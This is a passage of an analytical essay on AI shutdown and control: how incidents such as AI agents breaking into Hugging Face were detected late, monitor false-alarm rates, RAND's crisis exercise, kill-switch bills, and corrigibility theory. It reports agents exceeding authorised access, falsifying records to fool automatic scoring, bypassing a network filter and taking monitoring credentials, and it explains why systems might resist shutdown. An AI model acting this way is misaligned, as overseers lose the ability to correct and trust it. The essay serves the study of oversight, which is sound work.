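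If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/4 over a delay of *d* months. That is about 6% over the ten days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's disclosure, and about 60% over the twelve weeks in the Medicare case. The growth is between 70% and 100% for Anthropic's earliest breach, and could be well over 100% for Gemini. By the time outsiders learn what a model did, its developer may be testing one that can handle tasks twice as long.

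This doesn't prove that control is getting worse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people can do to monitor and interrupt them, but they point out that existing safeguards might keep an adequate margin even as the gap widens. Still, a four-month delay means that safety staff are always learning from an older generation of systems.

Attacks happen much faster than a doubling time, so a doubling time is the wrong measure for stopping one in progress. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, and about 30 hours later they were running their own code on its servers. Hugging Face later estimated that they had spent roughly two and a half days inside. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*, AI tools have cut the time needed for a cyberattack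 from days to hours. A developer that needs nine days to recognise its own agents is too late to stop such an attack, though it can still learn from it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough to act. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident closely, and the next one may look different.

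### Contained, but often found late

Every known case ended without a lasting loss of control, and there are good reasons to be reassured. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test rather than escape or do damage, and they were running without protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses for its public products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold in some tests. People also eventually found the problem, though nobody had planned for agents to cooperate in this way.

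But OpenAI's ability to stop its agents played no known part in ending the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. If the agents had tried to establish themselves elsewhere, they would have had that week to do it.

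The record also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all incidents are noticed within a month and the other half after two years. Six months after the incidents happened, the record would contain only the half noticed within a month, so the average delay would appear to be less than a month, although the true average would be about a year.

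Recent legal claims suggest that the public record is far from complete. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counts Hugging Face among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". According to Inc. Russia's account of the suit, most of them had not been public before, and OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* reports that two days later Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation into whether AI agents had broken into banks. She hasn't named the banks or brought charges. These are allegations, and a court may find that many of the 80 incidents were minor. But if even a quarter hold up, the table above covers a small part of what happened.

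A system that tried to hide would probably take much longer to find than the agents in these cases. The agents in the Hugging Face attack crashed a server, left tens of thousands of readable messages, and often stated what they were doing in their written reasoning. Some did try to conceal their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small experiments. They saw no agent successfully erase its past records, but they could not rule it out. According to OpenAI, most of this effort went into fooling the automatic scoring, and there was little sign that agents tried to fool human reviewers. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would have more reason to try. Models can often recognise when people are testing them, and monitoring their reasoning has become less reliable.

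Investigating an incident afterwards depends on AI too. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the account of the missed warnings rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

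METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo Research examine whether some of its models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. That study would reveal more about hidden misalignment than another noisy incident would, although Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

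The evidence so far supports some confidence that people will notice a large and careless group of agents, though perhaps only after weeks, and much less confidence that they will notice a careful system. The 90% chance of noticing used in an earlier example seems reasonable for the careless group but too high for the careful system. Lowering it to 50% in that example cuts the chance that the whole switch works from about 10% to under 6%. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. This is a personal opinion, but the worry is sensible if later systems get better at hiding before people get better at detecting them.

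### Why most alarms would be false

If attacks take hours and people take days to respond, a monitor could shut systems down automatically. But dangerous runs are rare (a run is one agent's attempt at one task), so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million runs, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous runs but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real.

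The result depends much more on how common danger is, and on the rate of false alarms, than on how many dangerous runs the monitor catches:

| Dangerous runs | Share of dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1% | About 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.1% | About 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.001% | About 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 99% | 0.1% | About 95% |

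The bottom row is closer to what happened in July, when about 1,200 agents out of some tens of thousands were using the message board. With that many misbehaving at once, a monitor of this quality would have produced a burst of mostly genuine alarms. It is harder to notice a single dangerous run among a hundred thousand ordinary ones.

Whether a shutdown should be automatic depends on what it stops. In the original example, catching one dangerous run means stopping about a hundred harmless ones. That is worthwhile if each stop only interrupts one agent's task, which someone can restart later. But if every alarm shut down a model that hospitals and public offices were using, the roughly 10,000 needless shutdowns in ten million runs would be intolerable, and the operators would soon raise the threshold or disconnect the switch. Automatic shutdown therefore makes most sense for single runs and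 test environments. Before stopping a whole model, a developer would want several alarms close together or some other confirmation.

A second monitor could provide that confirmation. If it were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the runs flagged by both would be dangerous. But monitors tend to make the same mistakes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 every time and missed 20 every time. If a monitor missed each attack half the time by chance, fewer than one in a thousand would escape all ten attempts. The misses in Anthropic's test were systematic, so running the same monitor again would add little. False alarms can be systematic too, since both monitors might flag a legitimate security exercise as an attack.

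People can check alarms instead, but this takes time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. After the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been fast enough in July. But spending half an hour on each of 10,000 false alarms would take 5,000 hours, so staff can check only a small fraction of alerts this carefully. A monitor would also have to choose which ones, and it could choose wrongly.

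OpenAI is also working on tools that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert, and according to Axios it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would help when staff are asleep or overwhelmed. They might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when people responded to a genuine alarm, correctly identified the evaluation that triggered it and decided to let it continue.

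## Deciding to shut down

OpenAI needed no new law or device to stop its evaluation on 27 June, because the agents were running on machines it controlled. But a working off switch is useless if the people in charge of it decide not to use it, and they may have defensible reasons.

### Who can stop a system today

A developer is in the best position to shut down its model, since it can see what the model has been doing, controls the servers and needs nobody's permission, but it also has the most to lose. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a blog post written after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, points out that a shutdown hurts particular people, such as shareholders and customers, while the benefit of avoiding an unknown chance of an unknown disaster is spread across everyone on Earth. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss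 Altman, but pressure from people around the company forced it to take him back. Senior employees had been about to receive millions of dollars from a share sale that his departure put at risk.

A reader commented on the post that the board failed because it had no convincing reason, and that switching off an AI system would work if people had such a reason. That may be true once an emergency is obvious, but earlier on, someone can usually find a sensible argument for waiting. Second Thoughts gives the example of NASA's Artemis I rocket. Managers left it on its launch pad as a storm approached in 2022 because moving it would have delayed the mission. By the time the forecast left no doubt, it was too late to move the rocket.

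A cloud provider, which owns the data centres where many models run, can also cut off a model's computing power. Sometimes the developer can't shut a model down completely without the provider's help. For example, Microsoft ran its own service based on GPT-4, so OpenAI could not have stopped every copy of that model alone. A provider would have to weigh its contract with the developer and the disruption to its own customers. It would also know less than the developer about what the model was doing, so it would probably wait for the developer or a government to ask.

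The US government has no law written specifically for shutting down AI systems, but it has used other powers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that, according to two members of Congress, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their cyber capabilities. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that an executive order of June 2026 also lets the government assess the most advanced models before release. When deciding on a shutdown, officials would have to consider the economy and rival states as well as the danger, often with evidence that only the company could supply.

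### RAND's exercise

The research organisation RAND has rehearsed a much worse emergency than the one in July. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Participants had no preparation and played two turns in two hours.

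In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The participants didn't know who was responsible. They considered shutting down digital systems to contain the attack, and military options against states that might be behind it.

All four groups discussed who the attacker might be, because the answer changed what they should do. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI system, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so misidentifying the attacker could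 ruin the response.

The participants also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to take disruptive action.

Every group wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to switch off some without switching off all. Any shutdown would have needed the cooperation of the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad.

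In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. The groups discussed counterattacks that ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China. (In September 2026, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents, according to Axios.) Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should start destroying suspect machines. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

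That pessimism is partly a product of the scenario, since RAND had decided in advance that the agents would spread everywhere. The participants also knew that nobody would suffer from their choices. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials or staff, and in one run nine of the twelve were junior analysts. Nobody played a company with revenue to protect. Smith and colleagues report what people discussed and wanted rather than how often they would have ordered a shutdown, so we can't use the exercise to estimate how likely a real government is to act. It does identify a plausible obstacle, and the July attack supports it. The scenario revealed the culprit after a week, while OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to identify theirs, even with both companies cooperating.

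### The company pauses of 2026

The AI companies decided to stop work several times that summer. The first time was in early July, when OpenAI briefly paused its cyber evaluations. It resumed them four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI paused more work in August. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company had paused internal work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter controls. According to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause on 18 August in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company apparently restarted because it considered the new controls good enough. Work that already met them could continue throughout, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on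 3 September.

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI's August pauses, these measures came after the company's own models had broken into other organisations.

OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Three days after the pause became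 public, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The lawsuit and criminal investigation of November have given the company further reasons for caution.

These decisions are evidence that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes stop. OpenAI postponed a product it planned to sell, which must have been expensive. But the companies mostly acted after an incident had shown them the danger, and they judged for themselves when it was safe to continue. They also stopped training, testing and a future release, which few people outside the companies relied on day to day. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks already use would be harder.

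### How dependence raises the threshold

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio says that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt work built around it overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models and have less money for alternatives.

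Suppose a model may be about to cause a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, and a week's shutdown has an 80% chance of preventing it. The shutdown costs $2 billion whether or not the danger is real. If *p* is the chance that it is real, the shutdown saves an expected *p* × 0.8 × $1 trillion, which exceeds $2 billion when *p* is above 0.25%.

Now suppose thousands of organisations have come to rely on the model, so that the same shutdown costs $50 billion. The threshold rises to 6.25%, although the model is no safer than before. In the earlier monitoring example, about 1 alarm in 100 was real, so an alarm would justify a $2 billion shutdown but not a $50 billion one.

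A company deciding for itself may set a higher threshold, because it doesn't bear all the damage:

| Who decides | Cost of stopping | Damage they count | Stop if the chance of real danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, before much depends on the model | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.25% |
| Society, once many services depend on it | $50 billion | $1 trillion | 6.25% |
| The company, counting only its own losses | $2 billion | $20 billion | 12.5% |

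The company in the bottom row would accept a danger fifty times more likely than society should accept in the top row. Ignoring harm to other people is enough to produce this gap, even if the company isn't reckless. This is a standard argument for giving someone outside the company the power to order a stop.

For an existential catastrophe, the same arithmetic gives a tiny threshold. If 8 billion lives are valued at $1 million each and future generations are ignored, a $50 billion shutdown would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above about 1 in 160,000. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably, and an operator who tried to follow this rule might be shutting down all the time. People would probably fall back on their judgement, and the certain loss from a shutdown is much easier to picture than extinction.

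Repeated waiting can also be disastrous even when each decision to wait is reasonable. Take the $50 billion shutdown, with a 10% chance that the danger is real. Stopping now has an expected cost of $70 billion, made up of $50 billion for the shutdown and $20 billion for the 2% chance that the danger is real and the shutdown fails to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose that a day's investigation would settle whether the danger is real, but that there is a 20% chance that a real danger will be too late to stop by then. Waiting then has an expected cost of only $40 billion, because most alarms would turn out to be false. But if the investigation settles nothing, waiting will look just as reasonable the next day. After five such days, there is a 67% chance that a real danger is too late to stop.

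Making shutdowns cheaper would therefore make people more willing to order them. If customers could switch to a backup that cut the cost from $50 billion to $5 billion, the threshold would fall from 6.25% to about 0.6%. Second Thoughts suggests keeping advanced AI out of critical systems and not letting much of the economy depend on one design. An older version of the same model is the easiest backup, but a poor one if it has the same flaw.

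Few organisations seem ready. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company that sells products in this area, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted.

### What the law allows

At the start of December 2026, no US law gave officials a dedicated power to order the shutdown of a frontier AI system. Several proposals would create that power or require companies to build a way to shut their systems down.

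| Measure | Who could stop what | Trigger | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | The homeland security secretary could order a company to limit or shut down a system | Listed kinds of loss of control, or serious harm from unintended AI conduct | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Developers could shut down their own systems | The company's judgement that a system is uncontrollable | A senator blocked a fast-track vote |
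| California's order of 18 September | Nobody; it asked state agencies for recommendations | None | In force, without any shutdown power |
| California's November recommendations | State officials could order a model to stop | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system could interrupt it | Their own judgement | Law, but the duty does not apply yet |

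Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow an order, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could start with milder measures, such as reducing the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order and keep the model's weights and records. Defying an emergency order could cost it $20 million a day.

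The bill has large gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and are offered to outside users by an operator that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Read literally, that could exclude a dangerous model in its first months on the market. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended in January.

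Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but let the developer decide whether to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it without a normal vote on 16 September, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later. The bill would help a developer that wanted to shut down a model but had no way to do it, whereas OpenAI did have a way on 27 June.

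California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required large developers to build a kill switch. His order of 18 September asked agencies how the state could require one after all (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, which Newsom presented on 18 November, would require developers to demonstrate that they could shut their models down, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to act (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

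Most of these measures concern shutting down systems, but California's recommendations also include a limited halt to development. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes a proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. *The National Law Review* reported that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The requirement applies to particular uses of AI, so it wouldn't oblige a laboratory to stop a training run. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to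 restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is closer to a government off switch, though it too concerns models on the market.

### The opponents' case

Rand Paul objected that a broad mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a committee to study the risks first. The size and revenue limits in Lieu's bill largely resolve the concern about small products, but shutting down a large model would still affect every medical program built on it.

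Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a stronger argument in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He seems right, because the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. A government order is better suited to a danger that lasts for weeks, such as a model that officials want to keep out of use until someone understands it.

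Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. That could happen, but it would be a loss only if competition were already producing reliable shutdown procedures. OpenAI's handling of its warnings doesn't suggest that it was. Thierer's stronger objection is that officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it well.

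### Abuse of the switch

A government able to shut down an AI company's main product could threaten to do so for political reasons. The homeland security secretary is a political appointee who would have to consult the other two officials but would not need their consent. A vague trigger makes abuse easier. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned blog post, criticizes California's proposal and a new federal outline, the SAFE AI Act, for relying on words such as "emergency" without specifying the evidence required. But precise triggers may miss a danger that nobody thought to list.

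A criminal or hostile state could also attack the mechanism itself, and a forged shutdown order could disable services across a country. Participants in two of RAND's runs raised security and civil rights concerns about building switches into large numbers of networked products. An AI system could plausibly interfere with a safety mechanism too, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool in July.

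Lieu's bill partly addresses this by giving the government no direct access to company servers. An official would have to send an order to the company, whose staff could check that it was genuine. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. California's version would also take effect at once, although a developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed and investigate afterwards. These checks look sensible because they restrain officials mainly after the system has stopped. A court hearing beforehand would protect better against abuse but could easily take longer than the emergency.

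The opposite failure is that an official with the power to order a shutdown refuses to use it. President Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters, so his administration might be slow to order one. Second Thoughts would give the decision to an independent body, like the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course. Another option is to let each of several bodies order a shutdown on its own. If a company, a state and the federal government each had a 40% chance of responding to a real danger, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be 78%. But if each also had a 5% chance of ordering a needless shutdown, the overall chance of a needless shutdown would rise from 5% to about 14%.

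The real gain would be smaller, because all three would rely on evidence from the same company. California's panel therefore also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had counted as such an incident, the state would have received a report under the 48-hour deadline twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face. A report on the fifteenth day would have arrived during the attack.

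## Making a system accept shutdown

Once someone orders a shutdown, the system has to stop. This is trivial for most software, but a misaligned AI might have a reason to prevent it. The off switch would then be least reliable in the case people need it for, so if alignment proves hard, people would lose their main backup as well as their first safeguard.

Some systems can't pose this problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from Google DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did, so its goals make no difference. They start to matter when a system knows about its off switch and is able to interfere with it. (Words like "goal" and "prefer" describe how a system behaves here, and don't imply that it has feelings.)

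### Why a system might resist

Omohundro's chess robot would resist being turned off because it could then play no more chess. It illustrates a general argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for many final goals in many situations. Staying in operation is an obvious candidate. If the argument is right, developers should expect resistance to shutdown even from a system whose goals they don't know.

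*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a mathematical version by Alexander Turner and colleagues. An agent in a small virtual world can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. If the rooms lead to four possible final places, and the agent's goal ranks those four and shutdown at random, then four out of five such agents would avoid shutdown because they rank another outcome higher.

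In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described the kind of agent that developers would want instead. They called it "corrigible", meaning correctable. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

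The last condition is easy to overlook. Without it, a system could technically meet the first condition by shutting down when told to, but defeat its purpose by having already built a successor that wouldn't.

Thornley has a narrower target, an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A program that did nothing would meet the first two requirements. He includes the third because developers could otherwise choose a useful system that resists shutdown over a safe one that nobody wants to buy.

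### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised, a robot's only aim is to benefit a human, but it doesn't know whether the human would like the result of an action it is considering. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with a chance of 0.6, and −20 with a chance of 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for the human to decide, a human who always judges correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot should wait, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is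 never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 14*e*. This beats switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. That sounds generous, but it depends on the robot having serious doubts. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes:

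| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is best if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The robot in the bottom row would bypass a human who is wrong one time in twenty. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the passenger to have an off switch. But a robot that is just as confident and wrong would also bypass the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot learns what the human values from the human's signals. If the human's judgement is imperfect, only an uncertain robot will leave the switch alone.

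Developers can't just make their systems as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking questions and be too inefficient to be useful.

Even a perfectly helpful system may bypass a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a file-deletion program. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. Running code that matches the computer has a payoff of +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. New code crashes an old computer, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails on a new computer without crashing it, for a payoff of −1. All four combinations are equally likely.

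If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on a new computer, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The human loses some control but gets a better result. Garber and colleagues also found that two obvious remedies, giving the human more information or giving the AI less, sometimes make the AI defer less often. In their model, the only simple way to guarantee deference is for the human to know everything relevant that the AI knows, which is unlikely when the AI is much more capable than its overseers.

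*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies two more gaps. An AI might not value learning about human preferences, or it might doubt that the human's decision would reveal what people prefer.

A more basic assumption is that the robot wants what the human wants, which may be false if alignment proves hard. Suppose instead that the robot scores +10 by its own standards whenever the action happens, regardless of how the action affects the human. Acting at once is then worth 10, while waiting for a perfect human to decide is worth only 6, because the human would stop the action 40% of the time. Making this robot more uncertain about human preferences would not make it more willing to wait, since those preferences don't affect its score.

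But misalignment comes in degrees. If the robot gives a weight of *w* to the human's benefit and 1 − *w* to its own score, acting at once is worth 10 − 12*w*, while waiting is still worth 6. It will wait if *w* is at least one third, so a robot that is mostly misaligned could still accept its off switch. If its own goal were worth 100 instead of 10, *w* would have to be at least five sixths for it to wait. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a system can accept shutdown with much less than full alignment, unless it has a lot to gain by continuing.

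### Thornley's theorem

Thornley asks whether an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it, if nobody can assume that the agent shares human goals. His first theorem is that if the agent prefers the outcome where the button is pressed to the one where it stays unpressed, or vice versa, it will try to bring about the outcome it prefers.

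For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that people will press the shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone, a 10% chance if the agent tries to stop them, and a 90% chance if it encourages them. If the agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4, the expected value of leaving the button alone is 7, of trying to stop people is 9.4, and of encouraging them is 4.6.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, most of them modest. The agent has to think at least one step ahead, rank its options consistently, and prefer a better chance of getting what it prefers. A more questionable condition is that the agent cares only about the result of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Developers could try to train an aversion to interfering. Thornley doubts they could be confident that the aversion was general and strong enough, because "interfering with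 the button" is a complicated idea and nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave.

An agent with no preference about the button would have no reason to touch it. Thornley's second theorem shows why such agents are hard to build. For example, an agent that can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one must, to be useful, prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one, which gives it a reason to keep running. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

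### Agents that don't care how long they run

This second result assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, so that if it prefers neither, it considers them exactly equal. Thornley proposes dropping that assumption. People sometimes prefer neither of two careers, and still prefer neither after a small pay rise in one of them. If they had considered the careers exactly equal, the pay rise would have made them prefer that one. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

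He wants agents to have such a gap between any two runs of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would prefer finding five facts in an hour to finding four, but would have no preference between either of these and finding any number of facts in a day. It would work hard in whatever time it had, but it would have no reason to spend effort preventing shutdown, because prolonging its run would never get it anything it preferred.

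Training can produce this behaviour in simple settings. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the run longer. Their reward scheme encouraged agents to vary the length of their runs. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length and to choose between the lengths almost at random.

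Making a system accept shutdown could be easier than fully aligning it, because the length of a run is much simpler than human values. A developer can measure it exactly and reward it correctly. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs also has less reason to fake good behaviour during training in order to survive until release.

The main doubt is whether the property would carry over from toy worlds to a system deployed in the real one. If developers could make a trait generalise that far, they might do better to train honesty and ask the system what it is planning. Supporters can reply that honesty is harder to reward correctly, since a trainer has to know when the system is lying. Critics also worry that an agent that doesn't mind being shut down might still build a successor to pursue its goal, and hide the successor because people would fight it if they knew. People would then see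 no resistance to shutdown until after they had shut down the original agent and left the successor running.

Thorstad objects that the safety method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two. An ordinary agent takes the long run, while Cullen and colleagues' agent picks either with equal chance and averages 1.5 coins. If the long run yielded 100 coins, their agent would average 50.5. The loss in coins has no limit, as Thorstad says, although with two equally likely lengths it cannot exceed half of what the best agent would collect. That is still a large loss for a company with competitors, so a developer might adopt such agents only if its rivals had to do the same.

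### Systems that seek shutdown

A stranger proposal is to make shutdown the system's main goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops this idea, which Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defended in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). The developer puts the system inside a weak barrier, with a stronger one around it and a shutdown button between the two. A system that can't get through the weak barrier works on its secondary goal of being helpful. If it becomes capable enough to get through, it presses the button before it can do much harm.

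Like the safety valve on a boiler, the device needs nobody to notice the danger or decide what to do about it. That is attractive, given how OpenAI handled its June alert. Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for it to work:

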